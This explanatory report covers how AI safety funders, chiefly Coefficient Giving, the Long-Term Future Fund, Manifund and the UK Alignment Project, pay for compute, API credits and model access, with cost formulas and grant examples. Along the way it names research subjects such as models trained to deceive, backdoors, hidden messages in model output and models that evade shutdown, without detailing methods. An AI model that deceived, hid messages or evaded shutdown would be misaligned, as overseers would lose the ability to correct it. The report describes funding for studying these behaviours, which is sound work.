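# How Open Philanthropy and other AI safety funders pay for compute and model access

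## What do safety researchers outside the labs have to pay for, and who pays?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Much of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rest happens at universities and nonprofits, and among independent researchers, who have no post at a lab, university or established institute. Lab staff can use their employer's chips and models, while researchers elsewhere have to pay for them or find someone else to pay.

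Philanthropic funders often pay these costs. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Grants that cover computing or the use of models have ranged from $1,500 to $160 million. Funders and researchers disagree about whether charitable money should pay for computing at all, or would do more good supporting work done close to the labs.

### Chips, credits and agents

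Compute means processing time on the specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run AI models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone may download them for free. Running the model still costs money, because a researcher needs to own or rent GPUs to work on it.

With a model's weights, a researcher can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. She can also read its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it produces an answer. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model, needs activations. A study that trains a model to deceive, to test whether a safety method catches it, needs at least fine-tuning. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found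 that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the ones researchers used most in conference papers from 2022 to 2024. It also notes that closed models often do not allow the same fine-tuning and adaptation.

For experiments on commercial models, researchers buy API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's model through its programming interface. Researchers can send queries and read the replies, which lets them test how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or cheats on a task it cannot solve, but not see how it arrived at the reply. Some companies have also offered fine-tuning through the interface, where the researcher supplies the examples and the company keeps the weights.

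The newest cost is inference, the running of a trained model, for AI agents that do part of the research. An agent works through a long task in many steps, writing and running code as it goes. The model assists with the research and need not be its subject, so ordinary query access is enough, but agents can use a lot of inference. Anthropic reports on its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest models on sale, that the model can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. An interpretability researcher may well pay for both the agents that write her experiments and the GPUs that run them.

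No frontier lab sells the weights of its closed models, so interpretability work on the most capable systems falls to lab staff and any outsiders a lab chooses to let in. The same is true of work on unreleased models. Other models are available with restrictions. Anthropic lists a price for Claude Mythos 5.1 but marks the model "limited availability". Many biology and cybersecurity questions put to Fable 5.2 go automatically to a less capable model, though teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply to a verification programme. This is an obstacle for researchers measuring dangerous capabilities, because their credits may buy answers from the wrong model. Access can also lapse. Anthropic apologised to customers when an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, became unavailable for a time.

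### What an experiment costs

The bill for rented chips follows from a simple product:

cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that a round of follow-up experiments in August 2026 took about 45 hours on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, over 81 runs. Runpod, a firm that rents out GPUs, lists the H100 in its late-2026 *GPU Cloud Pricing* at $4.39 an hour for the SXM version and $2.89 for the PCIe version. At those prices, the 45 hours would cost about $198 on the SXM version or $130 on the PCIe version. The whole project used more computing. Its earlier runs took roughly 150 GPU-hours on older chips and 100 hours on an Apple machine, and some experiments ran on eight-chip H100 servers without any record of the time.

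At the other end, running four A100s day and night for 123 days would cost nearly $26,000 (11,808 chip-hours at Runpod's price of $2.19 an hour). The A100 is the older Nvidia chip that Hao and colleagues found most common in their survey, and 123 days was the median length of a project. Hardly anyone keeps rented chips busy all the time, so $26,000 is closer to a ceiling for a project of ordinary size than to a typical bill.

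Companies that sell model access charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than an English word. Text the model reads costs less than text it writes:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose a researcher sends 2,000 test questions of 1,500 tokens each and gets back replies of 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 3 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so the test costs $24 plus $80, or $104. At OpenAI's list prices for its GPT-6 models, the same test could cost anywhere from very little to somewhat more than $104.

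| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $130 |

Patience can bring the price down. Anthropic's rate card halves the charge for Mythos 5.1 when a customer submits work in batches.

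The same formula applies to agents, but they use far more tokens. If a lead agent hands work to 100 subagents, and each reads a million tokens and writes 100,000, one run on Fable 5.2 costs $800 for reading and $400 for writing. Agents reread much of the same material at every step, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for rereading stored text. If 90% of the reading is charged at that rate, the run costs about $500, plus a fee for storing the text. Either way, one run costs several times as much as the 2,000-question test.

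### Falling prices and rising bills

All these figures will date quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI took five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in mathematics, science and games of skill, and worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

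The price of AI fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than 5-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold on a harder one.

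Safety researchers get the full benefit of falling prices only if last year's score is good enough for their purpose, and frequently it isn't. Findings about an old model may not hold for its successor, and the systems people worry about most are the newest. Prices for the newest models have fallen by much less than a factor of 13. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 and charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, a cut of one fifth. Running the 2,000-question test on GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6 Luna costs 100 times as much, which more than outweighs a year of falling prices. Greater use can also raise total spending. A group that spent $104 on one test last year might get the same quality of answer for $8 this year, but still spend thousands because it now has agents running every week.

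Chip rents have gone up. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that on-demand chips were sold out. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The spot rent of Nvidia's newer B200 was 28% higher in November 2026 than in May, according to *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. Interpretability researchers, who need chips, have therefore faced rising unit prices while unit prices have fallen for researchers who only send queries.

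### How much compute academics have

The newest survey, published by Hao and colleagues in October 2025, collected responses from 229 first authors about 312 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and the most common range was one to four. Among accepted conference papers from 2022 to 2024, the median was four. Papers often understate the number used. Where both a paper and its author gave a figure, 46% of the authors reported a higher one than the paper did, partly because papers leave out failed or unused experiments.

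The survey covers only people who finished a paper, so it leaves out researchers who dropped an idea because they lacked chips. It also has no separate category for safety research. The closest is security, which includes attacks on models and defences against them. Security had a lower median than other fields, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Older surveys, now out of date, give mixed evidence on how much compute limits AI researchers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers before 2025, and more of them named talent than compute as the main limit on their choice of projects. Both findings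 can be true, because researchers with few GPUs tend to think of projects that need only a few, and may then not feel short of compute.

Public money covers part of the gap in the United States. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal program that shares out computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls public cloud computing "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research and describes recent moves by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to let scientists pay for API services directly from their grants. Access to shared computing is also uneven. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users between 2014 and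 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Independent researchers are at a further disadvantage because they have no institution to apply through.

### Who the funders are

Governments fund most mainstream AI research. Of the roughly 1,000 papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify a type of funder, about 85% had government funding and 10% had foundation funding. AI safety has its own small group of philanthropic funders. The amounts below are estimates from public information and overlap slightly because some funders pass money through others.

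Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who still provide most of its money. In 2025 it gave more than three times as much to AI safety as the other six funders described here combined. About 70 people there work on AI safety. It usually finds projects to fund through its own research, but it also publicly invites applications on stated subjects through requests for proposals.

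Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. It directed about $60 million in 2025 and, based on the first half of 2026, might direct $350 million that year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to the field in 2025 and may give around $250 million in 2026. Its interests include biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety. It does not take general applications.

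The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made 27 safety grants worth about $10 million, with a preference for academics. Grants from both averaged between $350,000 and $400,000, enough to run a small team for a while, including its computing.

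Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund make grants of about the same size as the bills in the examples above. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is an open platform where every grant is public and "regrantors" each decide on their own how to give away a budget. In 2025 it made 234 grants totalling about $6 million, an average of about $26,000 each. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. It now pays out perhaps $3 million a year, less than it used to, and is reorganising, which may delay its payments.

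## What have Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving paid for?

### Chips for Berkeley

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,587,634 over three years to the University of California, Berkeley, for Professor Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy compute. The lab and others at Berkeley are to use it for AI safety research, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025). At the late-2026 prices given above, the grant would rent 22 to 34 H100s continuously for three years. That is enough for five to eight academic projects at once if each uses four GPUs, the median that Hao and colleagues found.

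In December 2019, before it paid for Steinhardt's compute, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years to fund his students working on robustness, value learning and related subjects, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019). The 2025 grant also covers three years, but it is more than twice as large and pays only for compute.

In between, Open Philanthropy funded two clusters, sets of linked machines that a research group keeps for its own use. In February 2022 it recommended $1,126,160 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, for a cluster at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The money also covered a part-time system administrator, which people who rent their chips mostly don't have to pay for. A second grant, probably made the next month, gave Hofvarpnir Studios $1,443,540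 over three years to build and maintain a cluster for Steinhardt's lab to share with CHAI's researchers.

These three compute grants add up to about $5.2 million. The true total is higher, because larger grants often include money for compute. For example, Open Philanthropy later recommended $500,000 over two years for CHAI's interns, to cover stipends, software and compute. Ajeya Cotra, a former grantmaker there, has said that the funder already pays for many grantees' API credits.

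### Paying to test agents

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy published two requests for proposals, both largely Cotra's work. The larger one was for benchmarks that would test AI agents on difficult, realistic tasks. Most benchmarks at the time tested chatbots on self-contained questions, and experts disagreed about how soon agents would match human professionals.

Open Philanthropy promised that these grants would include API credits and other compute, and expected them to run from $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years. It told applicants that realism mattered more than a low running cost. A benchmark could have as few as ten or twenty tasks, and a single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. At $1,000 a task, running 20 tasks three times on each of five models would cost $300,000, as much as the smallest grant Open Philanthropy expected to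 make.

Open Philanthropy closed the request in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. At least one grant was well below the stated range. It recommended $100,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute to build a forecasting benchmark with Steinhardt's lab. Several of the benchmarks have been used. British and American government institutes ran two of them, LAB-Bench and Cybench, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models' release, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*. Open Philanthropy had worried beforehand that better benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but decided that the benefits were larger.

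The other 2023 request was Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*. It offered API credits and compute only "if applicable", which makes sense because most of the cost of the polls, interviews and workplace trials it was meant to fund is people's time. Open Philanthropy closed the request in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants.

### The 2025 request for technical safety research

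Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety was the first of these requests to let applicants seek funding for compute alone. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and had more available if the applications were good enough. The request listed 21 research areas, from jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules) to the theory of how neural networks generalise.

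One of the five types of grant covered "research expenses" such as commercial model APIs, cloud computing, and firms that produce human data. Open Philanthropy expected to decide some of these grants faster than other applications. This type suited a professor or doctoral student who already had a salary or stipend. Its application form left out salaries and travel, so an independent researcher with no other income would have needed a project grant, which could cover both living and computing expenses for six months to two years.

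Grants would typically fall between $50,000 and $5 million. Even $50,000 is a lot of compute for one person. At current prices, it buys about 480 runs of the 2,000-question test on Claude Fable 5.2, or about 11,400 hours on an H100 at Runpod's higher price. It is also nearly twice the ceiling estimated earlier for an academic project of ordinary size. Open Philanthropy said it was open to quick grants for API credits, and the forecasting award shows that it sometimes went below its own ranges. But a bill of a few thousand dollars was closer to what the Long-Term Future Fund usually paid for.

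Applicants first wrote a 300-word expression of interest. They could submit as many as they liked and could expect an answer within two weeks. If Open Philanthropy was interested, it asked for a full proposal with research plans and a budget. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would usually be enough. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the proposal.

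A wait of about ten weeks, plus the time to write the proposal, is a problem for anyone who wants to study the newest model. Open Philanthropy predicted that a new AI system might become the most capable several times in 2025, at intervals of weeks or months. A researcher could easily have budgeted for one model and received the money after its successor came out.

Open Philanthropy let universities take no more than 10% of a grant's direct costs for overheads, which left more of the money for research. If a lab needed $200,000 of cloud computing and its university normally added 50%, the funder would pay $220,000 instead of $300,000. Applicants had to get their universities to accept the lower rate. Some universities waive overheads on donations, so Open Philanthropy was willing to consider structuring a grant as a gift.

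It also told graduate students to apply if they needed more compute for a more ambitious project, because few academic AI researchers had a budget for cloud computing. Students could lead applications themselves and did not have to wait for their supervisors to find the money.

### Conditions on compute and access

Researchers need to buy different things for different research areas. A study of how models choose between honesty and helpfulness can run on API credits. Work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, needs GPUs and an open-weight model. This is because Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 research areas, limits backdoor work to attackers who have full control of the weights.

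Some of the scientific standards in the guide also raise costs. Researchers who use a model's internals to steer or monitor it have to compare their method with the strongest alternatives. A team training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, may also have to fine-tune the whole model as a classifier, which can take far more compute than training the probe.

Open Philanthropy asked for an explicit compute estimate in only two areas, both of which involve training new models. One was small models that do more of their reasoning in readable text, and the other was model designs that are easier to interpret. Applicants had to state how much compute they would need to show whether their idea worked at all, and how much to show whether it could compete with existing methods. With separate estimates, Open Philanthropy could pay for the first test without committing to the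 more expensive second one. Large projects might have to meet the criteria for "moonshots", which include a strong research record and a convincing case that the problem is tractable. Open Philanthropy also warned that one kind of project, which would replace parts of a network with questions to another language model, was probably too expensive to train.

A separate 2025 request was about measuring dangerous capabilities. Grants ranged from $200,000 to $5 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, and the request set no particular conditions on compute. One of its three subjects was access for outside evaluators. Coefficient Giving listed the levels of access a lab might give, from ordinary queries through fine-tuning and activations to the full weights, and asked which an evaluator needs and what security risks each brings. It also wanted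 research on how a lab could prove it had run an outsider's test on a model without handing the model over.

A funder can pay an API bill within weeks, but no grant obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to open a closed model. Research on safer forms of access is a slower way to address this problem, and it works only if the labs adopt the results.

No list of awards from the technical request appears to be public, so the amount of the $40 million spent on compute is unknown. The Steinhardt grant dates from the same months, but Good Ventures does not list it as an award from the request.

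### A billion dollars in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by the head of that work. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

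Other totals for 2025 differ because they cover different sets of grants. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a training programme for safety researchers, puts the technical team's grants at more than $150 million. The $351 million figure also includes security and fieldbuilding. Neither figure is described as including grants for AI governance and policy, so the funder's total AI safety giving that year should be higher than both.

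Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the increase. It thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and it expects a wave of new donors, whose money will do more good if there are already strong organisations to receive it. Its staff have been encouraging the best grantees to propose bigger plans, with larger compute budgets for technical research and higher salaries. Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three. In the post, Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much of either grant is for compute.

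Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is four times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on the whole 2025 technical request, and about 30 times the three Berkeley compute grants combined.

Resolution wants to find more rigorous ways to align AI systems (make them pursue the goals their developers intend), or to show why that is hard. It plans to have AI models do part of the theoretical work, so its researchers will need many tokens. They will also need GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, but Resolution has ruled out large training runs. $1 million would pay for between 800 and 2,000 of the 100-subagent runs priced earlier. The grant also has to cover salaries, which Resolution sets well above the nonprofit norm, and a small budget for grants to others.

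Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base amount. The other $52 million, which is more than the 2025 technical request, depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organisation turns out to need. That seems sensible, because nobody can predict with much confidence what a year of AI-assisted theory will cost when token prices are falling, chip rents are rising and the number of researchers is still unknown.

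The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant. That is less time than Open Philanthropy allowed itself in 2025 just to decide on a full proposal. Coefficient Giving has since cut steps from its process, and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. He is setting up an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety.

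### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says staff time, rather than money, is now the main limit on this giving. In a May 2026 recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The post was apparently written by Luke Muehlhauser, one of Coefficient Giving's senior AI grantmakers. The organization had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

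A grantmaker who awards $30 million over about 230 working days has to average $130,000 a day, which leaves little time for small compute requests. At that pace, a $50,000 request for API credits justifies about three hours of work, including the budget check and the call, and a $5,000 request less than 20 minutes. A fast track for research expenses helps, but running it still takes staff time.

According to the same post, Coefficient Giving had closed a request for proposals so that staff could spend more time founding new organisations. This was almost certainly its AI governance *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 25 January 2026 for much the same stated reason. That request covered policy, law and some technical work such as model evaluations, so closing it had little effect on people who mainly needed compute.

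Coefficient Giving closed it to free staff time for finding founders and helping them start organisations, because it saw important gaps that no good applicant had offered to fill. By its account, this work takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so the aim was not to grant more money per hour. If it is right about those gaps, researchers with ordinary compute bills lose out even when their projects are good, because reading their applications takes staff time from work the funder values more.

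One commenter, who has chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage has to be so severe. The commenter said the fund hires temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A reply from Coefficient Giving's side gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. The organisation might want a wider mix of funders, or the extra spending might do some good but not enough to meet the funder's standard. It might also be waiting in a queue, or have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, and the staff could not investigate every such claim every few months.

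The last of these reasons matters much for compute because chip rents can jump within months, and a group's token bill can multiply within weeks once it starts using agents. A grantee with a two-year budget may need more money long before Coefficient Giving's staff have time to review its request again. The conditional $52 million protects Resolution from some of that risk.

In its governance request, Coefficient Giving stated that it usually wanted to start new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year. It preferred to leave smaller projects to other funders, but would still consider applicants those funders had turned down.

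## How do the Long-Term Future Fund and other funders supply compute?

### Two GPUs per student

Researchers whose projects are too small for Coefficient Giving have often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which has published detailed reasons for some of its grants. In April 2021 the fund gave David Krueger $200,000 for PhD students and computing at his new AI safety group at the University of Cambridge. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who assessed the application, explained the decision in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report.

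Gleave mainly wanted more academic safety labs. He thought only CHAI at Berkeley had a critical mass of people working on technical safety, and many students who cared about the subject ended up in labs that studied something else. He estimated that graduates of a safety lab would save six months to a year of catching up on the literature. A new lab might also recruit people with no ties to effective altruism, the charitable movement that had influenced much of the field until then.

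The lab Krueger was joining had about two GPUs per student, spread across small servers and workstations. Hao and colleagues later found a median of about twice as many GPUs for a single accepted paper. A student at the lab told Gleave that the shortage limited which experiments people could run and wasted their time.

Even so, Gleave did not reserve any of the money for GPUs. He saw a risk that Krueger might spend an unrestricted grant on a student the fund would not have chosen. But unrestricted money would let Krueger make quick offers to students who had to answer other universities soon. Krueger also had a strong incentive to pick good students, and Gleave wasn't sure the fund would pick better ones. Gleave thought these were strong reasons to leave the money unrestricted. A gift of GPUs would have removed the risk, but it would not have helped Krueger hire students.

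Gleave was less confident about the grant as a whole. He thought Krueger's lab would matter less if many experienced safety researchers took faculty posts, and that the short-term benefits alone only just justified the money. The Long-Term Future Fund arranged to receive the first $120,000 of anything the Survival and Flourishing Fund decided to give Krueger, so the grant would cost it between $80,000 and $200,000.

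### Small grants for compute

The fund's report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists about 130 grants worth roughly $5 million. Only three were for compute alone, totaling $13,500, or about 0.3% of the money. Another five, totaling $453,000, listed compute as one of several costs.

| Recipient | Grant | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Clymer | $1,500 | Compute for a benchmark on following instructions |
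| Felix Binder | $2,000 | Compute for an experiment on hidden messages in model output |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 | A year of compute to develop a training method |
| Simon Lermen | $13,000 | Stipend and compute to study models that evade shutdown |
| Effective Altruism Israel | $40,000 | Office, leadership, compute and food for a research group |
| Yuxiao Li | $45,000 | $35,000 stipend and $10,000 of compute for interpretability |
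| David Udell | $80,000 | A year's stipend and compute for alignment research |
| Anonymous | $275,000 | Stipends, compute and contractors for an interpretability platform |

Li's is the only mixed grant with a published split. Its $10,000 for compute and the three compute grants add up to $23,500 that certainly went to compute. The grant for the anonymous platform was the largest on the list, and if even a tenth of it was spent on chips, the total would more than double.

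Other grants probably paid for compute too, although their descriptions don't mention it. Applicants wrote most of these one-line descriptions themselves, and some left out costs they must have had. For example, Marcus Williams received $42,000 to train models using feedback from other AI systems, which requires compute, but the description lists only a stipend. The list also omits 13 grantees who received a total of $529,819 and asked the fund not to publish their grants.

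Clymer spent his $1,500 on renting A100s for his first technical safety project. At Runpod's late-2026 price, that sum would rent one A100 for about 685 hours. He wanted to know whether a model that learns to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on hard ones, where people may be unable to check its work. He used sandwiching, in which a non-expert who cannot judge the model's answers supplies the training data and an expert then judges the results.

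The project produced a published paper and a benchmark. Clymer and his co-authors found that reward models, which score another model's answers during training, did not automatically learn to judge whether an answer followed the instructions. They instead favoured personas that resembled text on the internet. This happened even on questions where the researchers were fairly confident that the model had learned the right answer. The fund had liked the project because it was cheap and tractable, and addressed an obvious problem in alignment. The result seems an excellent return on $1,500, though Zhang chose the project as one of a few highlights and warned that these were unlikely to be typical.

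Viteri's grant had the more distant goal of developing a training method that rewards prosocial behaviour and making a strong enough case for it that OpenAI or Anthropic would use it in their next large training run. Ten thousand dollars can pay for a demonstration on a small model, but the companies decide whether to use the method.

The fund supported its best-known technical work of the period through stipends. It had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and it supported Hoagy Cunningham. They worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that help researchers pick out interpretable features inside a language model. Anthropic published similar work around the same time. Zhang considered both groups' work among the year's most meaningful advances in AI safety. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed and argued that Anthropic's version was much more valuable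 because only its evidence was strong enough for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible but was not fully convinced.

An applicant's chances have also depended on how much money the fund had. It became more selective at the end of 2022 and again during 2023 as its cash ran short. By the time of the report, its standard had returned to roughly the early 2023 level. The fund had also decided to be stricter about mechanistic interpretability because other funders and employers now supported that work. This decision affected some of the researchers who most need GPUs.

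The Long-Term Future Fund is now smaller and is reorganising. It has not published a payout report for a long time, so there is little public evidence about its recent compute grants.

BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, runs a newer programme that offers rapid grants for GPU rental and API credits to people on its technical project course. BlueDot tells successful applicants in writing exactly what spending it has approved. The application takes most people under 15 minutes, and BlueDot usually replies within five working days. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals, which also had a category for research expenses, took about ten weeks.

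Manifund relies on part-time regrantors who already know the people they fund. In 2025, 13 of them gave away $2 million. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person notices a few good opportunities that others miss. It also thinks it can recruit regrantors faster than a foundation can hire staff. One of its early grants, $143,000 in 2023, helped start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. The grant was a success, but Manifund chose it as an example while raising money for the programme.

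### The Alignment Project

The largest pooled fund is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had reached £27 million when it announced its first 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million. Other governments, foundations and companies also contribute, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. More than 800 teams applied, and the average award works out at about £450,000.

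The institute does not appear to have published how much of this is compute. At the launch, the UK government promised up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits alongside grants of up to £1 million per project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also provide compute. If the £27 million includes the AWS credits and researchers use all of them, the credits make up a little under a fifth of the total. Researchers can also spend their cash grants on cloud computing, so compute's share could be higher.

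The UK AI Security Institute decides case by case how much of an award is cash and how much is compute credits. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute required each applicant to belong to an academic institution, a registered nonprofit or a company, so an independent researcher would have had to find a host or set up a company.

The institute pays cash grants monthly, after the team has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A team that rents chips with grant money therefore has to pay the cloud company first and wait to be reimbursed. A university can usually manage that, but a two-person nonprofit may not have the cash. Credits avoid this problem because the team never receives a bill.

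The rules on costs also favour renting over buying. Cloud computing counts as a direct cost, which the grant covers in full, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. For minor equipment, applicants have to subtract what it will be worth at the end of the project:

eligible cost = purchase price − resale value

Projects were expected to last four to six months, and a new GPU server keeps much of its value over that time. If a team paid £30,000 for a server that it could later sell for £24,000, it could charge only the £6,000 difference to the grant. The institute also does not fund capital spending for long-term use.

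An applicant can claim overheads of 20% of labour costs with no further paperwork. Since this is based only on labour, a larger cloud bill doesn't increase the university's share, though it could under Open Philanthropy's 10% rule. The institute doesn't allow contingency costs, so a team whose chip rent rises halfway through has to cut its experiments or find money elsewhere. Resolution, by contrast, can draw on a reserve if it needs more compute.

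The institute had planned a second round for the summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that applications are now closed and that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. British researchers can still apply for public computing for general AI research. One scheme from UKRI, the national research funder, provides computing time but no money, so applicants must already have a salary.

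### Cash, credits or a shared cluster

Safety researchers have argued for years about whether funders should run their own chips. In *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, a LessWrong post probably from 2022, Lauro Langosco proposed an organisation, independent of any university, to run a cluster for academic groups and independent researchers. Langosco later co-wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023–24 report.

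Langosco's main complaint was that researchers wasted time applying for compute grants, maintaining small servers and setting up their software again each time they changed machines. University rules made it hard to buy hardware, or to pay engineers enough to look after it. A central organisation could offer better salaries and run larger machines at a lower cost per user. It would help independent researchers most, because some had no access to GPUs with enough memory for large models.

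One commenter told Langosco to drop the cluster and pay researchers' Google Cloud bills instead. Google's TPU Research Cloud already gave researchers free time on TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI, but they still had to pay for storage and ordinary machines. The commenter said many people left more than $50,000 a month of TPU time unused because they couldn't cover these other costs, which came to less than $500 a month. If that was right, each dollar from a funder would have let researchers use a hundred dollars' worth of computing.

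Langosco agreed that paying the Google bills was very likely worth doing, and that a cluster would be much less urgent if that worked. But he worried that Google could end the programme at any time, and thought a cluster would be safer in the longer run if enough people wanted one. The commenter replied that if Google did stop, researchers would be no worse off than before, while a cluster would tie up money in hardware that was going out of date. The commenter also thought that renting is nearly always better than buying for deep learning.

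The commenter's advice depended on a gift from Google. Without it, the choice between renting and buying comes down to how busy the chips are:

owner's cost per useful hour = yearly cost of owning and running a chip ÷ (8,760 hours × share of hours in use)

Suppose a chip costs $13,140 a year, including power, staff and its loss of value. Each hour of use costs $1.50 if the chip runs all the time and $6 if it runs a quarter of the time. Runpod charges $4.39 an hour for its faster H100, so owning is cheaper if the chip is busy for more than about 34% of the year. A single lab with a few students may well use its chips less than that. A shared cluster is more likely to be busy enough, because one group can use the chips while another is writing up, although groups with the same conference deadlines will all want them at once. Owning chips can also protect against rising prices.

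The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs a shared computing cluster that by its own count has supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers. Those figures show demand for free computing, but not how many of the papers would have appeared without the cluster. The Foresight Institute, another nonprofit, is opening sites in San Francisco and Berlin that offer office space, grants and on-site computing.

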